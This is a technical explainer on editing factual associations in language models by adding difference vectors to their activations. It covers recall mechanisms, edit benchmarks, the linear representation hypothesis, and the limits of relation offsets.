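# Editing relational facts in language models by adding difference vectors to their activations

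## What is being edited, and what is being added?

A language model is a program that continues text, and it learns many facts in training. Given the words "Paris is in the country of", for example, it continues with "France". Knowledge editing tries to change such an answer without retraining the model, usually because the answer is wrong or out of date. Many editing methods change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Others leave the weights alone and add a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's intermediate results, or activations, while it runs. The vector is usually a difference, such as a vector for "in Germany" minus one for "in France". Researchers call this activation steering, and they also use it to change tone, topic and behaviour. When the vector is no longer added, the model goes back to answering "France".

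Most of the founding experiments used GPT-2 XL (released in 2019, with 1.5 billion weights), GPT-J (2021, 6 billion) and Llama 2 (2023, 7 to 70 billion). These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still use them. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, ran all their tests on GPT-2 XL and the smallest Llama 2, and they acknowledge that their findings may not apply to larger or newer models.

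### From prompt to answer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In GPT-2 XL that vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, and each layer adds two things to the vector at every position. One comes from attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions (and only from earlier tokens to later ones). The other comes from a small feedforward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

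h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

where h(l, i) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. The vector h is the hidden state, also known as an activation. Since the layers only ever add to it, the hidden state at each position is a running sum, and that running sum has had a name since Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021): the residual stream. By the end of GPT-2 XL, 96 separate contributions have gone into it at each position. A researcher who adds one more vector is doing what the layers do already.

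The model computes its answer from the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt. It has one vector w for each token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2 XL. To score a token, it multiplies that token's w with the hidden state entry by entry and sums the products. The softmax function then turns the scores of all the tokens, called logits, into probabilities.

In an invented example, "France" has a logit of 14 and "Germany" has a logit of 9. Adding αv to the final hidden state, where α is a number and v a vector, changes each token's logit by α(w · v), where w is that token's unembedding vector, ignoring a rescaling step just before the multiplication. If v raises Germany's logit by 2 more than France's for each unit of α, Germany has the higher logit once α passes 2.5. This arithmetic no longer holds if the same vector is added twenty layers earlier, because every later layer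 then responds to an altered input. The effect then has to be measured by experiment.

### A fact, and how the model recalls it

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and later work has kept the notation. For Paris, the triple is (Paris, is in the country of, France). An edit replaces only the object, giving (Paris, is in the country of, Germany). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes changing a fact the model already holds, as in the Paris example, from injecting one it lacks, such as a footballer's move to a new club after the training data ended. The model receives a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, rather than the triple itself, and the object is whatever it generates next.

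The subject and relation sit at different positions in the prompt, so the model has to combine them somewhere. To find out where, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention from the last position to earlier tokens within a band of neighbouring layers. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which carry the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, and this drop occurred at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

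By the time attention uses it, the subject's hidden state holds information about the subject beyond its name. Geva and colleagues took the state at the subject's last token, converted it into token scores as if it were a final state, and compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens with words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of them matched. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. The early MLPs add most of this information. Switching off ten consecutive MLP layers lowered the match rate by about 88%, while switching off ten consecutive attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

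Attention in the upper layers then picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top-scoring token. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention selects the answer rather than just passing along the top-ranked token. In the prompt "Paris is in the country of", for example, early layers add French and Parisian attributes to the representation of "Paris", information from "is in the country of" reaches the last position, and attention there retrieves "France".

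About a third of the prompts do not show the fetching step in this form, and reading a hidden state as words is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. But Meng and colleagues had reached a compatible conclusion with a different method. They corrupted the subject with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored hidden states one at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points.

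### The addition, and where the vector comes from

The whole intervention fits on one line:

h(l, p) becomes h(l, p) + αv

Someone has to choose the steering vector v, the steering coefficient α, the layer l and the token position p.

Finding the vector is the hard part, and the field's early work was largely a search for easier ways to do it. Adding and subtracting word vectors was familiar from word2vec (2013), where it solved some analogies. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) added vectors to the hidden states of a language model as it ran. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector, added it inside the smallest GPT-2, and adjusted it by gradient descent (many small corrections, each in the direction that helps most) until the frozen model produced that sentence. This worked almost perfectly, but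 each sentence needed its own search.

In the same paper, Subramani and colleagues computed a difference vector by averaging the steering vectors of 100 positive Yelp reviews and subtracting the average for 100 negative ones. Adding a large enough multiple of this vector changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty".

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, dropped the search altogether. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the hidden states at one layer, and subtracted. Two runs of the model give a vector. One pair of prompts differs in plenty of accidental ways, though, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to get rid of the accidents:

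v = (1/N) Σ [h(positive prompt) − h(negative prompt)]

Here N is the number of pairs. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question, ending in different answer letters. Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies at random from pair to pair, but it doesn't remove an accidental difference that all the pairs share, however many pairs there are. This mean difference has become the standard method, and *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) both use it unchanged.

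Finding a good coefficient takes trial and error. When Subramani and colleagues steered the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment, coefficients of 0.5 and 1 left it unchanged, 1.5 produced repetitive text about bitter taste, and 2 gave "the taste is unpleasant." Panickssery and colleagues found that text quality fell as they raised the coefficient. Values of the coefficient α are not comparable across papers, because they multiply vectors of different lengths.

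The layer matters at least as much. Subramani and colleagues recovered their sentences with an overlap score of 100 out of 100 at layers 6 and 7 of 12, but the score was 34 at the input and 7 just before the output. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effect in Llama 2 7B around layer 13. Turner and colleagues tried a vector for the topic of weddings at GPT-2 XL's layers in turn, and it worked best at layer 6 of 48, which is much earlier relative to the model's depth. Researchers usually choose a layer this way.

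Turner and colleagues add their vector near the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the prompt, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* adds its vector at the position just before the answer. The outline of recall suggests two places to edit a fact. An edit could change the subject's last token in early layers, so that Paris already carries German attributes when attention retrieves one. It could also change the last position in late layers, after "France" has reached it, to alter the answer directly.

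Some evidence from Cao and colleagues fits the second option. They edited the last token's hidden state in GPT-2 XL, one layer at a time, using a fitted affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) instead of just adding a constant vector, as plain steering does. The edit succeeded less than 1% of the time at layers 0, 5, 10 and 15. The best variant succeeded 19% of the time at layer 25 and 63% at layer 30. This is roughly what one would expect if the old answer reaches the last token only in the upper half of the model, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

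### Three differences that look alike

Papers on steering speak freely of "difference vectors", and the phrase covers three things that are easy to mix up.

A relation offset is the object's vector minus the subject's, such as France − Paris. Ideally, it is the same for every city and its country, so adding it to Berlin would yield Germany. It represents the relation "is in the country of" rather than any particular country. Adding it to Paris gives France, which is the right answer, so using a relation offset by itself retrieves a fact without changing it.

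A difference of concept directions is a vector such as "located in Germany" minus "located in France". Each direction is a unit vector that represents a relation with a specific object. The difference doesn't include the subject, Paris, so if it works for Paris, it should also work for Lyon and Marseille. This is the vector one would want for an edit if the linear representation hypothesis holds, which says that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of hidden states.

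A prompt difference is the model's hidden state on one text minus its hidden state on another, at a given layer and token. An example is the state at the end of "Paris is in Germany" minus the state at the end of "Paris is in France". It is the easiest of the three to obtain and the hardest to interpret, since it contains everything that differs between the two runs. For example, one text ends in "Germany", so the vector may only make the model more likely to write that word, without changing where the model locates Paris. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use a different contrast. Their target text tells the model not to mention the old object, has it repeat a sentence with the new one, and then gives the original prompt. For Paris, the difference between that text and the bare prompt would include the effect of being told to repeat something, so they also collect source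 states from a prompt that asks the model to repeat the old fact.

A little algebra shows how the confusion arises. Take the offset that would lead from Paris to Germany and subtract the one that leads from Paris to France:

(Germany − Paris) − (France − Paris) = Germany − France

Paris cancels out, leaving a difference between the vectors for two countries. This looks just like a difference of concept directions, but the vector for the country Germany may not point the same way as the vector for "located in Germany", a trait that a city can have. Averaging prompt differences over many French cities might bring the result closer to that trait, but this would need to be tested.

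### How researchers score an edit

Most papers use CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built. The facts are false because the model should initially assign them a low probability, so that a successful edit reflects a real change. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives an example record that changes the workplace of the singer Selma Kurz from Vienna to London. The record contains the edit prompt, two paraphrases of it (such as "Selma Kurz took up work in"), and neighbourhood prompts about other people who worked in Vienna, including Leibniz.

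Accuracy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object in reply to the original prompt. Generality is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's answer stays the same. If an edit meant to make the model place Paris in Germany also makes it place Lyon there, the edit counts as accurate but lowers specificity.

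Success can be counted in two ways, which can give quite different scores. Meng and colleagues require only that the new object be more probable than the old one. A model that now gives Germany 2%, France 1% and some third word 40% passes. Scialanga and colleagues require the model to output the new object, so the same model fails. Under the looser rule, GPT-2 XL scores 22% without any edit, because it already preferred the false object in some cases.

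ROME, an editor that rewrites part of one layer's weights, has a paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL of 96% in its original paper but 74% in tests by Scialanga and colleagues. The stricter rule probably explains much of this gap, although the samples and software also differed. The probability comparison is still used, for example in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026).

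A vector added on every prompt will change the activations for Lyon as well as Paris, so some methods protect specificity with a scope detector, which switches the intervention off when a prompt does not concern the edited fact. Scialanga and colleagues measure the distance between the new prompt and the centre of a set of sample prompts about the fact, and intervene only if that distance is below a threshold. They say that their specificity depends mainly on this detector. A high specificity score can therefore result from the detector keeping the vector out of prompts about Lyon, in which case it is little evidence of how the vector would have affected them. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) makes the test harder by putting the edit before a prompt about a neighbouring subject: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in".

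CounterFact does not check whether the rest of the model's knowledge follows the edit. For that there is RippleEdits, the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, and steering papers mostly use its "Popular" part, which concerns well-known subjects. Four of its six tests recur in them. With Paris moved to Germany they would look like this:

| Test | Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | Which country is the City of Light in? | Germany |
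| Compositionality I | What is the capital of the country that Paris is in? | Berlin |
| Compositionality II | In which country is the city where the Louvre stands? | Germany |
| Relation specificity | Which river flows through Paris? | The Seine, as before |

Both compositionality tests require two steps. In the test about the capital, the model must use the edited fact and then recall something it knows about Germany. In the test about the Louvre, it must start from another subject and reach Paris. The benchmark's other two tests cover logical consequences (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling) and relations with several objects, where adding a new sibling should not delete the old ones.

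Cohen and colleagues count only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. For GPT-2 XL on the Popular part, that left 71% of the questions. The filter is fair, since a model that couldn't give the Louvre's location before the edit can't be tested on reasoning that depends on it. But because failed edits are excluded, a method that fails on half its edits can still score well on aliases, and the failures show up only in its accuracy.

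Scores on these tests depend heavily on which edits are used. Scialanga and colleagues report that their method, applied to GPT-2 XL, scores 50% on Compositionality I and 58% on relation specificity over the Popular edits. Cao and colleagues ran the same method on the same model with 120 of those edits, chosen so that each had at least one two-step question, and got 60% and 38% respectively.

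## Why would moving along a direction change a fact?

If researchers add the vector at the very end of the model, it changes the model's output scores by simple arithmetic, regardless of what the model has learned about Paris. They usually add it earlier, where they rely on the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence for that hypothesis is good for some concepts and poor for others.

### The last hidden state

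Take the prompt "Paris is in the country of", with Germany as the new object and France as the old one, and let h be the rescaled final hidden state at the last position. Each word's score is w · h, so once αv has been added, Germany's lead over France is

lead after the edit = (w_new − w_old) · h + α (w_new − w_old) · v

The first term is the lead before the edit.

Suppose France starts 4 points ahead and the projection, (w_new − w_old) · v, is 0.5. Each unit of α then gains Germany half a point, so Germany overtakes France once α is above 8. The softmax turns a lead of g into a probability ratio of e to the power g, which gives these figures:

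| Steering coefficient α | Germany's lead | Germany's share of the two countries' combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +2 | 88% |
| 16 | +4 | 98% |

Under the stricter rule for success, overtaking France is not enough: a vector that points partly towards Austria could make Austria the answer.

The term that α multiplies does not contain h, so the shift is the same for every prompt. With α at 10, Germany gains 5 points on France after "Paris is in the country of", after "Lyon is in the country of", and even in unrelated text such as a recipe. Prompts differ only in how far France led before the shift. The model now answers Germany where France led by 4, but still answers France where it led by 9. Without a scope detector, a vector added at this point can't target Paris alone.

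At the last step, there is always a vector that raises the new word's score relative to the old word's, as long as the two words have different vectors. If v is w_new − w_old, its dot product with that difference is the squared length of v, which is positive. The same method would raise "teaspoon" relative to "France", so successful steering at the last step is not evidence that the model has a direction for being located in Germany.

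### Adding the vector earlier

If the vector goes in at layer 20 of 48, the 28 later layers respond to it as well. For a small α, the total change in Germany's lead is roughly

α (w_new − w_old) · Jv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix recording how much each entry of the final state moves when each entry of the layer-20 state moves. J depends on the prompt, because the attention patterns and MLP outputs do. If the projection of Jv were 0.5 for the Paris prompt and 0.1 for the Lyon prompt, and France led by 4 on both, Paris would need a coefficient above 8 and Lyon one above 40. This makes the effect harder to predict, but it also gives a fixed vector some chance of changing one city and sparing the other.

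J also changes as the state moves, so doubling α doesn't necessarily double the effect. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They averaged the hidden states for each day of the week, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the state at the day's token around the curve in equal steps. At layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day's average but changed rapidly between days. At layer 28 of 32, it changed more smoothly. So at an early layer, a coefficient that appears to have no effect may be only slightly too small to change the answer.

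### What the hypothesis adds

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), Elhage and colleagues popularised the modern form of the hypothesis in 2022. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defined it precisely for concepts with two values, such as male and female.

Each concept has many pairs of output words that differ only in that concept. For gender, these include king and queen, and man and woman. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because the words king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations of male or female and English or French.

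Park and colleagues then define two directions for a concept W. One applies to the vectors of output words, written γ. A direction γ_W represents the concept if, for every pair,

γ(second word) − γ(first word) = a positive multiple of γ_W

The other definition applies to final hidden states, written λ. Switching the context from "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," changes the odds of the concept but not of anything separable from it. A direction λ_W represents the concept if, for every such pair of contexts, the difference between their hidden states is a positive multiple of λ_W.

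They prove two results from these definitions. First, if the next word must be one of a pair, the log odds of one over the other are proportional to γ_W · λ, so the same direction works as a readout for every pair. Second, adding λ_W to the hidden state raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but doesn't change the odds of "King" over "king", because capitalisation is separable from gender.

For a change from France to Germany, the pairs might be France and Germany, French and German, and Paris and Berlin. A single direction shared by all of them would be far more substantial than the difference w_Germany − w_France, which exists whether or not the pairs share a direction.

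Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B to see whether each concept's word pairs shared a direction. For each concept, they averaged the differences for all pairs but one and checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed the same way. The pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for 26 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part. In a steering test on the prompt "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word as they raised the coefficient, and "king" fell out of the top five.

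This is solid evidence for word-level concepts at the final layer, but a fact edit needs more. The definition requires pairs of single tokens, and one pair can stand for several concepts, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. France and Germany differ in language and government as well as location. The concept is also a property of the next word, and the definition doesn't refer to Paris. Even if the hypothesis held perfectly, it would provide a vector that turns French answers into German ones in general.

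The proofs also cover only the last layer, and Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues note that experiments have nevertheless repeatedly found the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, in the middle of the network. They list the reason as an open problem.

### Reading, pairing and steering

When researchers call a concept linear, they may mean that a linear probe can read it from the hidden state, that the differences between paired words share a direction, or that adding a direction to the hidden state changes the output. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the state's entries, w · h, trained to separate examples that have the concept from examples that don't. Park and colleagues show that the three meanings agree at the last layer under their definitions. Elsewhere, each has to be tested separately.

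A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can score well by memorising word identities. A probe for "located in France", for example, might learn a list of names such as Paris, Lyon and Marseille. Even when the hidden state does contain the information, later layers may make little use of it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with 9 billion weights. They split the hidden state at layer 20 into thousands of smaller features and ranked them separately by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13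 to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

An accurate probe also doesn't identify a single direction to add, because many probes can reach the same accuracy with different weights (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) used probe weights and mean differences to classify a model's errors on medical questions. The two methods were about equally accurate (51.2% and 51.5%, where guessing gives 33%), but the cosine between their directions was only 0.23 to 0.54, where 1 would mean the same direction. Liu also tried 29 ways of steering the model away from one type of error, and none improved its accuracy. However, the signal for that error was weak. The probe detected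 it with 71.6% accuracy, while always choosing the more common class would have scored 66.7%.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a further, mathematical reason. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. For example, suppose hidden states have two entries, and the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1). Multiplying the first entry of every hidden state by 10, and adjusting the weights that read it to compensate, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But the probe must then become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings, while the steering vector must become (10, 1) to have the same effect, so the two now point in quite different directions. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

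Park and colleagues supply such a rule for the last layer. They estimate the covariance of the output-word vectors, which describes how their entries vary together, and compute

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

A shared direction between paired words therefore isn't necessarily a good steering vector. Adding γ_W would raise the odds of "queen" over "king", but it would also shift any other concept Z in proportion to γ_W · γ_Z. The correction is meant to eliminate that unwanted shift.

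Steering can also work when a probe can't read the relevant information from the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens for the objects influenced the final count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens, but they no longer influenced the final count.

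### More concepts than dimensions

A hidden state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, so at most 1,600 directions can be mutually perpendicular. The model presumably needs to represent far more cities, people, topics and grammatical features than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, it fits them in by letting their directions overlap slightly. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, write the hidden state as

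h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + noise

where each v is a unit vector for one feature, each f is the amount of that feature present, and n is larger than the number of dimensions. The arrangement can work because most features are absent from most texts. A sentence about Paris rarely involves teaspoons, so a small overlap between the two seldom matters.

Steering adds a large amount of one feature to the activation h. Liu writes that adding one feature's direction under superposition "inevitably perturbs others". If a later layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, then adding αvᵢ changes that reading by α(vᵢ · vⱼ). Two random unit vectors in 1,600 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.025 in size, so a coefficient of 8 shifts each unrelated reading by about 0.2. This shift is small, but it affects thousands of features at once. Related features probably overlap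 more, so steering towards Germany may change the readings for Austria or the German language more than those for unrelated features.

The vector is usually computed as a difference of means, which keeps any accidental difference that all the pairs share. If the prompts about German cities mention beer and those about French cities mention wine, the vector also includes the difference between beer and wine. Pham and colleagues point out that a difference of means also misses any feature that has the same average in both sets but varies more in one of them.

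Park and colleagues reported that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This is weak evidence of an orderly geometry, because random directions in a large space are already close to perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Park and colleagues' comparison of real word pairs with random ones.

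### Days, countries and other concepts with many values

Country can take many values, not just yes or no, so it doesn't obviously fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. The best-known counterexample to that version is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and replaced only the day's position on the circle, setting the rest of that hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state, which shows that the models were using the circle to work out the day.

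If the days of the week lie on a circle, the direction of "one day later" changes from day to day. The step from Thursday to Friday points about 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, which is almost the opposite direction, so no single offset can move every day to the next. Adding the difference Tuesday − Monday still moves Monday to Tuesday. Curvature is therefore a bigger problem for a relation offset, which has to work for every pair, than for a swap between two known values.

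Moving a state partway towards another may not produce a meaningful state in between. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the state slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues disagree. In their tests, clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and the phrase "very rainy" moved it about as far as phrases about time did. Moving the state along the curve had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. If countries work similarly, we have no reason to expect a state halfway between France and Germany to mean Luxembourg.

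For categories such as animals, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park and others, represents each one as a polytope, a many-cornered shape. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, studied countries directly, along with animals, vehicles, plants, days and years. Several of their methods model a concept as an affine subspace, which is a flat region that need not pass through the origin:

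h = Lq + b

Here b is the average hidden state for the concept, which sets the location of the region. The columns of L are the directions in which the region's members vary, and q specifies a point in the region. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* models such concepts the same way.

Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from each region, moved the model's hidden state towards them as the model continued neutral prompts, and checked whether the text mentioned the concept, such as a country. Across four models, affine subspaces worked more reliably than single directions and covered more of each concept. Much of the advantage came from the offset b rather than from the choice of directions. No method consistently did better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

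Their task was to make a model write about some country, while a fact edit has to replace one country with another. For that purpose, the offset cancels:

(Lq_Germany + b) − (Lq_France + b) = L(q_Germany − q_France)

So a difference vector can lead from one country to another even if countries occupy a many-dimensional region. One of the methods in *MAxBench* builds L from such differences between class averages. The counterexamples rule out a single "country direction" with France at one end and Germany at the other, but each swap could still have its own direction.

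### Linearity as an approximation

Defenders of the hypothesis mostly accept these exceptions. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and changing activations, grants that some representations aren't perfectly linear but argues that many high-level concepts behave linearly enough for practical use. Engels and colleagues call the circles they found linear in one sense, because each lies within a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but they reject the idea that every feature needs only one dimension.

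An apparent failure can also come from looking for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first used linear probes to detect whether a square held a black or a white piece, and these reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly.

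That example supports the defence, but if a failed test can always be explained by a wrong choice of concept, no result counts against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing it one case at a time, for a named model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and stating whether the claim is that the information can be read or that the model uses it. For the Paris example, the test would be whether adding one particular vector at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL changes the country the model gives for Paris. Success with sentiment in another model would be little evidence that it does.

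### Steering as a shift in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, assume that the hypothesis holds and work out what steering should then do. By a model's belief in a concept they mean the probability it gives that concept over its alternative. In Bayesian terms, the log odds of the concept are the sum of its prior log odds, which hold before any evidence, and the evidence in the prompt. They propose that steering changes the prior and that examples in the prompt supply evidence:

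log odds = b + aα + evidence from N examples

Here b is the starting value, a is a constant fitted to the data, and the evidence grows more slowly than N. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve as α increases, like the figures for Germany above.

The effects of steering and prompting should also add up. If France starts 4 points ahead of Germany and each unit of α reduces that lead by half a point, steering alone needs a coefficient above 8. If a sentence in the prompt placing Paris in Germany reduced the lead by 2 points, a coefficient just above 4 would be enough.

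Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would agree with statements typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one. They varied both the number of examples and the steering coefficient. The formula's predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

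For two competing words, the log odds are the difference between their scores, so this is the same equation as at the last hidden state. Surprisingly, it also fits vectors added at an intermediate layer, even though later layers could have distorted the effect. But steering worked only in one or a few layers, broke down at large coefficients, and had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers, and the effect can vary widely between prompts even when the average is smooth.

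Bigelow and colleagues considered only concepts with two values, and they did not test edits to facts. If their account also applies to facts, it predicts that edits will tend to lack specificity, because a change to the prior applies whatever the prompt is about.

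## Is a relation a single difference vector?

The idea that one relation offset, object minus subject, could serve every pair in a relation comes from word2vec, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) computed Paris − France + Italy and found that the closest word was Rome. Paris − France represents the relation between a country and its capital, so adding it to Italy should give a vector close to the one for Italy's capital.

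They tested the idea on 19,544 such questions covering 14 relations, from capitals and currencies to plurals and past tenses. Their best model answered 65.6% correctly, which is impressive given that it had to pick one word from a very large vocabulary. Some of a smaller model's errors show that an offset can specify a relation too loosely. The offset from Japan to sushi gave tapas for France, and the offset from Microsoft to Ballmer, its chief executive, gave Yahoo for Google.

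The two words in a pair, like the two prompts in a pair, also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the relation. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten word pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points.

### What the analogy test measures

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question when they searched for the closest word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that this can produce the right answer even if the offset contributes nothing. For example, in the question "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", adding a small offset to "scream" gives a point that is still close to "scream". The search cannot return "scream" itself, so it returns the next closest word, which is probably "screaming".

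Linzen therefore proposed comparing the method with baselines that leave the offset out. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) found that, for plural nouns, taking the word closest to the query word was right 70% of the time, and adding the offset improved on this by only 10%. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that the search usually returns one of the words in the question unless they are excluded. The offsets of different pairs in a relation are not similar enough, so the sum usually stays closer to one of those words than to the right answer.

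The offsets may still contain information, and plurals are an especially easy case for the baseline because "cat" and "cats" are so similar. But a city and its country are less alike, and the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the offset method gets worse as the two words in each pair become less similar. So a high average score on analogies is weak evidence that offsets work for facts.

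### What a fixed offset cannot express

Suppose that o = s + r held exactly for every subject s and object o in a relation, with the same offset r each time. For "is in the country of", this would give

Paris + r = France and Lyon + r = France

so Paris and Lyon would have the same vector. The reverse relation, from a country to its cities, has the same problem, because France + r can be only one point.

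Relations that run both ways are worse still. If Marie is Pierre's spouse, then Pierre is Marie's, so

Marie + r = Pierre and Pierre + r = Marie

Substituting one equation into the other gives 2r = 0. The offset is then zero, and the two people have the same vector.

Researchers ran into these limits with TransE, which learns vectors for the entities and relations in a database of facts by making s + r close to o. *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2020) notes that TransE gives very similar vectors to all the objects that share a subject and a relation, even when they are otherwise quite different. *Knowledge Graph Embedding Bi-Vector Models for Symmetric Relation* (2019) works through the spouse example and proposes representing such relations with more than one vector. *RotatE* (2019) replaces addition with rotation, so a half-turn takes Marie to Pierre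 and another takes Pierre back to Marie. An affine map can do this too, and it can also map Paris and Lyon to the same vector, which helps explain why it predicts language models' answers better than a fixed offset does.

In practice, nobody requires the sum to equal the object exactly. It only has to be closer to the right object than to any other, and this solves the problem with Paris and Lyon. The point s + r is closer to France than to Germany when

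2(s + r) · (France − Germany) > |France|² − |Germany|²

where |France| is the length of France's vector. The city's vector matters here only through its dot product with France − Germany. With 200 countries, the differences between them span at most 199 dimensions. Of the 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2 XL, that leaves at least 1,401 in which Paris and Lyon can differ as much as they like.

In the same inequality, the offset adds the same amount to the left-hand side for Paris as for Berlin, so it can't separate French cities from German ones. The city's vector must already contain that information. At most, the offset makes the closest vector a country rather than a river or a language. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that, during recall, early layers add facts about the subject before attention extracts one.

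A single vector r still fails for the spouse relation even if we accept the closest match. For Marie + r to be closer to Pierre than to Marie, r must point at least partly from Marie towards Pierre. The reverse question requires r to point at least partly from Pierre towards Marie, and no vector can do both. The weekdays fail for a similar reason, since the seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero and no vector can point partly along all of them.

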